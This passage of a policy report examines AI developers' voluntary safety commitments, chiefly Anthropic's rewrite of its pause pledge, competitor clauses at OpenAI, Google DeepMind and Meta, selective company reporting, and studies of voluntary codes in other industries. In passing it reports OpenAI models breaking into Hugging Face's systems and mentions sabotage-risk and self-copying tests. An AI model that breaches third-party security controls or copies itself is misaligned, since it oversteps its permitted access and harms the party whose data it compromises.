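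Anthropic keeps a limited pause pledge in an appendix. It covers what Anthropic calls highly capable models, those that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If only one competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it at similar cost, but does not commit to a delay.

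The conditions change the effect of uncertainty. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as dangerous if it couldn't show otherwise, so doubt led to stronger safeguards. Under version 3.0, the duty to delay doesn't apply if Anthropic is in doubt about its competitors, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to resolve that doubt.

In most other situations, the main constraint is disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but goes ahead partly because it thinks it adds little to that risk, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument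 is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Williams and Freund regard the reports as a real improvement, especially because no other frontier developer explains its decisions about internal models in this way. They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards already in place. But they find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't keep its remaining unilateral promises.

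#### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has revised version 3 of its safety framework four times, most recently on 8 July 2026 with version 3.4. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes a little further by stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this creates no duty.

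Anthropic has also redefined highly capable models, which affects when it must delay. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic chose the rate of improvement, which is harder to double because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Version 3.4 gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

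That clarification narrowed the pledge, but version 3.4 also lets a model qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. Other revisions also strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Anthropic gave the Trust power to demand an outside review of its Risk Reports, but it now promises to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff.

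### Is the case for the change convincing?

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.1% if no company sells a model that helps with weapons, 1% if one company does, 1.1% if two do and 1.15% if three do. Once two companies sell such a model, a third company that pauses reduces the chance by only 0.05 percentage points.

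Each of the three companies can make the same calculation about the other two and accurately describe its own marginal risk as tiny, yet together they have raised the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1.15%. A company that pauses alone may therefore achieve little, but that is a poor reason for calling any one model acceptable. Anthropic recognised this in 2023 when it refused to include competitors' models in its baseline.

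#### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a serious argument if the other developers are less careful and Anthropic's research depends on having the most advanced models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both judgements, so outsiders have reason to want evidence for them.

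The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic had to act in February 2026. The company wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its previous policy let it lower its safeguards if that situation arose, so it could have kept the pledge and used the exception when necessary.

Williams and Freund think it was better for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly than to keep one it wouldn't follow. They argue that if Anthropic had waited and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Version 3 doesn't remove this incentive, because a small marginal risk can still help justify going ahead. But it does require Anthropic to admit when the total risk is high, and it gives the board and the Trust a chance to refuse.

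They also argue that Anthropic leaves out a benefit of pausing: it would be a credible signal that a leading developer considered the risks serious, and it could push governments and competitors to act. A developer that reported an unacceptable risk while defending a release would not get the same reaction. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and still released its flagship soon afterwards, but that is little evidence of what would happen in the long pause that Anthropic fears.

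If Anthropic is right that no company can solve the problem alone, it has a strong reason to campaign for regulation. Williams and Freund think it has done less than this argument calls for, though they accept that the political climate is difficult. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

#### Did strict triggers discourage honesty?

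Another argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because declaring that the model had crossed a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's record gives this some support. It moved Claude Opus 4 to level 3 without conclusive evidence, but its level 3 safeguards were ready by then. The decision was harder for the threshold covering models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

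Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the much higher one about doubling the pace of AI progress. This fits both Anthropic's account of a bad incentive and a less flattering account, in which the company removed a requirement just before it would have applied. The change made fairly little practical difference, because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway, and its new Risk Reports cover similar topics.

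Even if the incentive was as bad as Anthropic says, the company could have let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold, instead of weakening what happens at one. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends something similar for the whole industry, with third parties judging whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But it must obtain an outside review of its own reports only when a model is highly capable and the public report has significant redactions. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do this work more widely. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to hire such organisations would help create them.

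#### Was revision always allowed?

Anthropic can fairly say that it never presented its policy as final. In 2023 it promised periodic updates and compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it". It had a formal process for changes, and it followed the publicly visible part of that process by publishing version 3.0 with a changelog. In 2025, Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if the company could walk it back. A spokesperson denied that it could do so at any time, saying the board had to approve changes.

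A right to revise a promise doesn't necessarily extend to every part of it. The 2023 text describes updates as defining higher safety levels and making "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures". Anthropic used that power in 2024 when it replaced detailed lists of safeguards with broader standards. Removing most of the duty to pause is a different kind of change, because that duty applied when the safeguards weren't ready. A reader in 2023 would reasonably have expected the technical details to change but the duty to pause to remain.

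Board approval doesn't fully answer this objection. It makes a hasty change less likely, but it comes from the company's own directors, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Insiders also interpret the policy. Under the 2025 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settles any unintentional ambiguity.

### Did Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firm?

Williams and Freund largely accept the reasons for version 3, but they too write that Anthropic gave the impression its pause commitment was binding and "failed to correct that impression". Some people lost trust in the company's other commitments as a result.

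Karnofsky describes version 3 as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. "Implied" has some basis, since the 2023 policy derives the pause from the system of safety levels, and the announcement used the word "implicitly". But that policy also explicitly commits Anthropic to pausing training. The 2025 policy is just as explicit. Under it, Anthropic would pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed level 3 security, and would resume only once that security was in place. It would withdraw a released model if it could find no other way to reduce the risk, and delete the weights if it couldn't protect them.

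Anthropic itself undermines the claim that the pledge was always conditional. In version 3.0, it writes that its previous policy committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Note 17 means this isn't quite accurate, but if the company that wrote the note could describe the policy as unconditional, it is understandable that outsiders read it that way too.

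Critics debating the change online said that Anthropic employees had told them the policy bound the company, without mentioning any condition about competitors. Defenders replied that they had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Outsiders can't check those conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the published texts. Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses for voluntary commitments in earlier published writing, so people who followed his work closely had some warning.

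Judged by the five tests from earlier in the report, the claim that the pledge was always conditional fits the text from October 2024 onwards, but fits the 2023 text only in an emergency. It also conflicts with the way Anthropic introduced its own policy in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic didn't draw attention to the condition until it wanted to change the policy. Anyone who now says that version 3 merely makes an old condition clearer is reading the earlier policies selectively.

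Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what counts as breaking one. If the situation it feared had not arisen, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it came due, so it has not been shown to have trained or released a model that the pledge would have stopped. But people also rely on promises before they come due. Contract law accounts for this by letting people sue someone who announces in advance that they won't fulfil a contract, unless the contract lets them withdraw. Anthropic had reserved a right to revise its pledge, so the comparison isn't exact. The fairest description is that Anthropic openly withdrew a promise it had let people think was firmer than it was.

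### What other developers promise about competitors

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its safeguards depend on competitors. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

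Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom in the February 2025 version of its framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Meta doesn't need an exception for matching competitors. Its "uniquely enable" threshold may never cover a model that is only as dangerous as a competitor's, so Meta might have no lowered safeguard to announce.

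| Developer | When competitors matter | What limits the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Another developer reaches or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Marginal risk helps justify going ahead | Publish the analysis; board and Trust approval if it plays a major role |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change; stay more protective than that developer |
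| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others don't adopt similar measures | No fixed minimum |
| Meta | Other models already enable the same harm | None needed, because the threshold isn't crossed |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these because it sets a minimum, although a minimum based on a careless competitor could be very low. Anthropic's version 3 requires more explanation but sets no minimum beyond the company's own plans.

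Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that several of the five top-ranked companies had weakened their pause pledges. This is consistent with the worry, but it doesn't show that Anthropic caused the trend. Google DeepMind added its clause about a year before version 3.0, and OpenAI added its own about ten months before, though both did so after Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024.

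### Does version 3 still carry out the Seoul commitment?

Anthropic promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below its thresholds for intolerable risk, and rewriting its policy doesn't release it from that promise. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that the policy "helps satisfy" the Seoul commitments, but version 3.0 of the policy doesn't contain that sentence.

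Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could double the pace of AI progress but can't protect the model from theft by a hostile state. Two competitors are about to finish similar models with equally weak security. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop until it improved its security, unless it used the exception in note 17. Under version 3, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors don't have strong safeguards. Anthropic could report that the risk was high, argue that it was adding little to that risk, and go ahead if its board and the Trust approved.

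Anthropic could defend this under the Seoul text, which lets each company set its own thresholds and does not clearly rule out defining intolerable risk as the extra risk a company's model creates. But Anthropic would then need to state how much extra risk is too much, and version 3 contains no such limit. Its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead can end in approval however high the total risk is.

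The Seoul signatories also agreed that their approaches could evolve if they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic did explain its changes. That allows a company to improve its tests, move its thresholds or choose different safeguards. It probably doesn't allow a company to remove the point at which it would have to stop, since this was the strongest promise in the text.

Version 3 therefore only partly carries out the Seoul promise. It requires Anthropic to hold back a highly capable model when the company is clearly ahead or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards. In the situation that most worries Anthropic, where competitors are close behind and careless, the policy leaves the decision to the company's leaders. They may still choose to pause, which would keep the Seoul promise even though the policy doesn't require it. But if Anthropic cites version 3 as proof that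 it has implemented the Seoul commitments and doesn't mention this gap, it will be reading them selectively.

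## How do companies, governments and campaigners cite the same commitments?

People often cite a voluntary commitment to advance their own aims rather than to settle what it means. A company may want to look responsible or to influence a bill, and a government may want credit for acting. Campaigners usually want to show that a company has fallen short. All of them have reasons to choose the passages that help their case.

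### Companies' own accounts

In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that argues for binding rules on AI, asked companies to describe their work on each numbered promise in the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord. The accord, which 27 companies had signed at the Munich Security Conference that February, contains eight commitments to counter deceptive AI content in elections.

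The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that twelve companies replied. Seven of them had signed the White House commitments. The centre published the emails, starting with Amazon's (Schrantz, 2025).

| Company | How it answered on the White House text | What it passed over or had not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| Google | All eight commitments, by number | Any sharing of dangerous capabilities with governments |
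| OpenAI | All eight, plus training and public education | When it published GPT-4o's safety report relative to launch |
| Inflection | All eight | Watermarking and regular public reports, both still planned |
| Palantir | All eight, in their "spirit" | Red-teaming of its own models, since it doesn't focus on building them |
| Stability AI | Under three broad themes | Protection of model weights, reports on its models' limits |
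| Amazon | Under no numbered headings | Protection of model weights, reports on its models' limits |
| Microsoft | Not at all; it discussed only the elections accord | All eight |

Amazon's reply began with its own eight "dimensions" of responsible AI rather than the White House's eight commitments. Schrantz gave a fairly full account of red-teaming and watermarking. On security, she described how Amazon encrypts its customers' data, which is different from protecting model weights. The centre had asked about each commitment, so these omissions make the reply selective. Amazon may simply have been in a hurry, because a colleague had explained days earlier that unexpected absences were delaying the answer.

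Microsoft's omission of the White House commitments is harder to judge. The company described its election work in great detail, including training for the election authorities of 26 countries. But its representative had spoken to the centre beforehand about what would be appropriate to provide, so they may have agreed to leave the commitments out.

Google and OpenAI both cited newer commitments as evidence that they had kept earlier ones. Google listed its signing of the Seoul commitments under its earlier commitment to share information about risks with companies and governments. OpenAI's list for the same commitment included attending the Bletchley, Munich and Seoul meetings, and a day of demonstrations, panel discussions and receptions during the UN General Assembly. A company can do these things without sharing any information about a dangerous model. However, OpenAI also reported giving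 the US and UK AI safety institutes early access to its o1 model, which is much closer to what it had promised.

OpenAI gave weaker evidence that it was helping citizens understand AI and its limitations. It pointed to customer stories on its website about a recruitment site, a university and a drug company that use its products. These are mostly advertisements, and OpenAI offered them in place of the public education it had promised, which is harder to provide.

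The reply also listed a system card for GPT-4o dated August 2024 as evidence of public reporting, without mentioning that the model had been available since May. It described how more than 70 outside experts had assessed the model's risks. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Both accounts could be accurate, but OpenAI's reply gave only the first.

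Meta gave a more direct answer when critics said that it didn't test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the White House text. A spokesperson told Transformer that Meta doesn't test for this specifically but does test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. Meta openly substituted one test for another, but the substitute covers only part of the risk, since a model that fails at hacking could presumably still copy itself if someone gave it access to a server.

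#### Does earlier work count?

Several companies cited work they had begun before making their commitments. To show that it rewarded outsiders who find flaws, Palantir cited a bug bounty from 2019, four years before it signed. OpenAI cited a grant programme on democratic input to AI that it had announced in May 2023, two months before it made its commitments. Google said its efforts built on work it started in 2014.

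This is fair as evidence of compliance, just as someone who already exercises every week can keep a promise to do so by continuing. But it is poor evidence that the commitments changed anything, and companies rarely separate the two claims. MIT Technology Review's survey faced the same difficulty. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024), which summarises the survey, notes that companies might have made their progress on red-teaming and watermarking without the commitments.

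Stability AI offered somewhat better evidence that the commitments had influenced it, having set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after signing. Inflection's reply was unusually candid about what was missing. Eighteen months after promising outside testing and public reports, it wrote that it was "exploring ways" to involve independent experts and planned to publish regularly.

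#### Who gets an answer?

Companies that signed the elections accord were more likely to answer a senator than a research institute. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half answered the Brennan Center or supplied a progress report for the accord's website. In their letters to Warner, companies addressed only 75% of the commitments on average. X, for example, told him that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe how they detect it.

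Adobe shows how a company can openly emphasise one commitment over another. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, Adobe stressed its role in founding an industry initiative to label the origin of content. A Brennan Center rating sheet (2025) records that Adobe did less to detect fakes because it thought detection technology didn't yet work well. Because this reason is on record, readers can dispute it.

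### Commitments as arguments about new laws

The White House commitments last only until similar regulations take effect, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, so citing them as an argument against such regulations contradicts their stated purpose.

Amazon's vice president of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments, Transformer reported. That description fits almost any position on a bill, because either a strict law or a weak one could build on the commitments.

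Critics have used the same commitments to argue that law is necessary. On the day of the announcement, EPIC called for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails" from Congress and regulators. Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told a Senate committee that the many voluntary agreements of the previous year were evidence that self-regulation wouldn't work, although he also called them positive steps. The number of agreements doesn't establish that self-regulation wouldn't work. He would have needed to show that companies weren't keeping the agreements, or that keeping them wasn't enough. He made a stronger argument from Facebook's experience, saying that in 2018 it voluntarily reduced the number of viral videos on its platform and lost the audience to TikTok.

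#### OpenAI and SB 53

OpenAI has used voluntary and semi-voluntary agreements on both sides of the argument. In August 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 53, the successor to a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national security risks.

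Lehane had some good reasons. Companies that meet one demanding standard gain little safety from describing the same work again in another format. Unlike a state, a federal agency can also run tests that require secret information. He added that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, which were unlikely to obey them. That argument is weaker because it applies to every American regulation.

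The main flaw in Lehane's proposal is that it would have rewarded companies just for signing. A company like Mistral AI, which signed the EU code without publishing its Seoul framework, could have counted as compliant with a law that mainly requires developers to publish one. An agreement with the federal centre would have been enough on its own, even if it covered only national security tests. The proposal would have been much easier to defend if it had exempted developers only from duties they could show they were already meeting elsewhere.

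Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from similar practices. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that the bill would legally require what leading developers already did under their own frameworks, and that without such a requirement, competition might tempt them to cut back. Anthropic's rewrite of its own framework in February 2026 gives that argument some support.

A year after Lehane's letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's definition of serious incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition closely matches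 an incident OpenAI had disclosed a month before the request, in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

Press accounts differ on whether this was a reversal. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called it "a surprising 180", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) called it a change of emphasis, because the 2025 letter never mentions SB 53. That is accurate about the letter's wording but understates its effect. The letter reached the governor while the bill was before the legislature, and its proposal would have let OpenAI satisfy the new law with agreements it had already made or announced.

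The Hugging Face incident can't explain the whole change. On 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) already praised state safety laws as steps towards a national standard, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism". OpenAI wanted similar rules everywhere in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it asked California to defer to federal and European arrangements, and by 2026, with SB 53 in force, it was presenting state laws as the basis for a federal one.

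OpenAI has an interest in the new position too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could become a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The objection has limited force for now, because SB 53's framework duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Kimura accepted that the rules could help OpenAI and also be necessary.

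A week later OpenAI backed a California bill on children's use of chatbots. In its letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the bill builds on safety measures the company had "long supported and advanced" through its products. A developer that supports a law requiring what it already does has to change little, while its less careful competitors have to change more. The law may still be a good one, but such support is weaker evidence of a company's commitment to safety than support for a duty it doesn't yet meet.

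Under the five tests, OpenAI's changed view of SB 53 isn't in itself a selective reading, since a company can change its mind about a law without misdescribing a promise. The 2025 letter is more questionable because it treated signing an agreement as equivalent to carrying it out, a reading that favoured the company, which had just announced it would sign.

### What governments emphasise

Governments have their own reasons to present commitments favorably. President Biden called the companies' 2023 promises "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer, although the text did not make anyone responsible for checking them. Senator Warner made better use of a voluntary accord when he wrote to ask its signatories what each had done.

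The international summits have come to cover other subjects alongside safety. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 concentrated on frontier AI and warned that it could cause catastrophic harm. In the Seoul Declaration six months later, governments described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the concentration of market power. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

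The Paris statement praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. It did not address whether the companies had kept them, even though the Paris summit was the deadline for the safety frameworks promised at Seoul and several signatories had missed it.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit statement, for different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

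Britain's objection is consistent with the concern about severe risks it showed at Bletchley. But within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias, which the Bletchley Declaration had listed among the issues to address. Governments may openly choose new priorities, so neither this change nor the Paris statement is a selective reading. A government would be reading selectively if it cited its security work as proof that it had carried out the whole Bletchley agenda.

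### When campaigners read more than the text contains

The Brennan Center, for example, interpreted the elections accord expansively when it rated companies. The accord suggests actions under each commitment, often introducing them with phrases such as "this might include". But according to the methods appendix of the centre's report, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a company generally had to complete most of these actions to earn the rating "commitment met".

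Google, for instance, wrote in one progress report that it supported media literacy efforts. The centre rated this as partial fulfilment because Google named no specific actions and didn't cover the range that the accord suggested. The first reason is sound, but the second treats suggestions as requirements. The promise is worded so loosely that a company could keep it by doing one of the suggested things thoroughly.

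The centre also gave the same rating to commitments that a company had "not met" and those on which it had provided no information. Of these ratings, 65.5% went to companies that hadn't submitted a report. Anthropic received one because its letter to Warner covered seven commitments and left out public education. As with the zeros in the White House scores, the rating may reflect only a lack of evidence, but a reader who sees only "commitment not met" could easily think the company did nothing.

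The centre has a reasonable defence. It applied less scrutiny where the accord's language wasn't binding, excused companies from commitments that didn't fit their products, and took their factual claims on trust. The signatories had also promised transparency to the public, so a company's silence counts against it on that commitment, though not automatically on the other seven. An assessor who refuses to use the examples in a vague text may have nothing else to measure companies against.

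The ratings are even, because the centre used the same published criteria for every company. It gave Google the top rating for public education because Google's letter to Warner described €25 million of spending on media literacy and other specific projects. The ratings are also open, since anyone can compare them with the companies' replies. Timing is weaker, because the centre told companies in December 2024 that it would evaluate their answers but didn't mention in its letter that the example actions would be the standard. On balance, the centre read the accord too broadly but not selectively. PauseAI stretched the Seoul text in a similar way when it claimed, in its letter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that late publication violated the spirit of a promise to assess risks.

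Campaigners' strict readings sometimes have more support in the text than they first appear to. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks developers' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models even though the White House commitments covered them. The full White House text supports him, because it lists "unsafe behaviors" among the weaknesses that companies should reward outsiders for disclosing. But it also lets a company include its AI systems in an existing bug bounty, and doesn't specify which flaws that programme must accept. Stein-Perlman himself conceded that a bounty with many exclusions "arguably complies". His complaint is therefore strongest as a criticism of how little the commitments require.

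## What happened to voluntary codes in other fields?

Some voluntary codes in other fields have run for decades, long enough for researchers to compare companies that joined with companies that didn't. American chemical companies that adopted their industry's code did not cut pollution faster than other chemical companies, and outside certification made no measurable difference. US members of the UN Global Compact adopted more policies but also accumulated more serious problems. The best argument for a non-binding text is a diplomatic agreement, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which gave dissidents in the Soviet bloc promises they could quote against their own governments.

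### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Except for those living near a plant, people rarely distinguished one company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

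The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices, which specified procedures for companies to set up but no results to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. A decade later, one board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had yet to expel anyone for falling short.

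*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked anyway. US law requires factories to report toxic releases whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. The study used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year. A plant that emitted more than predicted was classed as dirty for its type. This let them compare a large pesticide factory with similar factories instead of with a small maker of industrial gases.

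Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, polluted more for their type of company than non-members did. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to improve non-members, by drawing public attention to them.

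The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined late or left early, because most members had belonged from the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

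Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that participation reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that companies already had a strong reason to prevent accidents, because an explosion wrecks their own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

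The chemical industry's voluntary programme also seems to have protected its reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its programme. King and Lenox had warned that a shared code could act as a "smoke screen", making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. Companies could then enjoy a better reputation without cutting their emissions any faster.

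### Did outside certification help?

King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary programme may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it. The trade association moved partly in that direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the association replied to the research by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, independent auditors had to certify every member's management systems.

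Two later studies compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after this change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Khanna and Vidovic worked on both studies, so the results are not entirely independent.

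Some earlier writing is more optimistic about certification because it relies on a draft of the emissions study. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) cites a 2013 version as showing that members began to pollute less than non-members once certification was introduced, but the published version doesn't support that claim.

These results don't show that outside checks are useless. A study can miss a small effect, and an average can hide plants that improved a lot. The Responsible Care auditors also checked only whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass while emitting as much as before.

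Studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also uses outside auditors, have had mixed results. Berliner and Prakash cite one that found certified American facilities complied better with clean air law, and another that found no improvement in the regulatory record of British facilities.

The most encouraging example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another's safety. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, thought it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Twice, the institute gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

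Nuclear operators therefore had a reason to listen that chemical companies mostly lacked. They were also few and faced little competition, so a careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one. Rees's account covers a single industry and can't separate the effect of the inspections from the effect of the regulator. King later reached a similar view of self-regulation in general, writing in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

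### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact asks little of its members. Since 2000, companies have joined by having their chief executive sign a letter supporting its principles (now ten) on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members are supposed to report on their progress every year, but nobody verifies the reports. Until 2009, a company could go four years without sending one before it lost its membership. Georg Kell, then the compact's director, said it had kept the entry barrier "intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join, learn from others and improve.

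Berliner and Prakash tested whether members improved. They followed 2,950 publicly traded US companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 joined the compact. They measured improvement with a widely used set of ratings in which analysts list each company's strengths and concerns.

The strengths were mostly policies and programmes, such as recycling schemes or a written human rights policy. In one category, a company could earn credit just for acknowledging that climate change affected its operations. The concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and major controversies over working conditions at suppliers. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to fix. Earlier research on the environmental ratings supports this, finding that a company's concerns tracked its pollution but its strengths did not.

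Companies that joined gained, on average, about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than non-members over the same years. Membership was followed by more policies and more of the problems those policies were supposed to address. This looks like decoupling, though the ratings can't show what happened inside any company. In one version of the analysis, the gain in strengths was no longer statistically significant, and the rise in concerns was only weakly significant.

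The study's main weakness is that it includes only 42 member companies, so a few bad cases can move the average a good deal. Ratings also depend on how much attention a company gets. A company that advertises its UN membership may attract journalists and campaigners, who then uncover controversies that would have gone unnoticed at other companies. Berliner and Prakash tried to allow for this and found signs that analysts paid more attention to members' strengths, but not to their concerns. That check couldn't compare each company with its own earlier record, so it only partly addresses the problem.

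### The self-selection problem

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary code, so those that join may already differ from those that don't. A well-run company might sign because it already complies, and a company in trouble might sign to improve its image. Simply comparing members with non-members can therefore make the code look more or less effective than it is.

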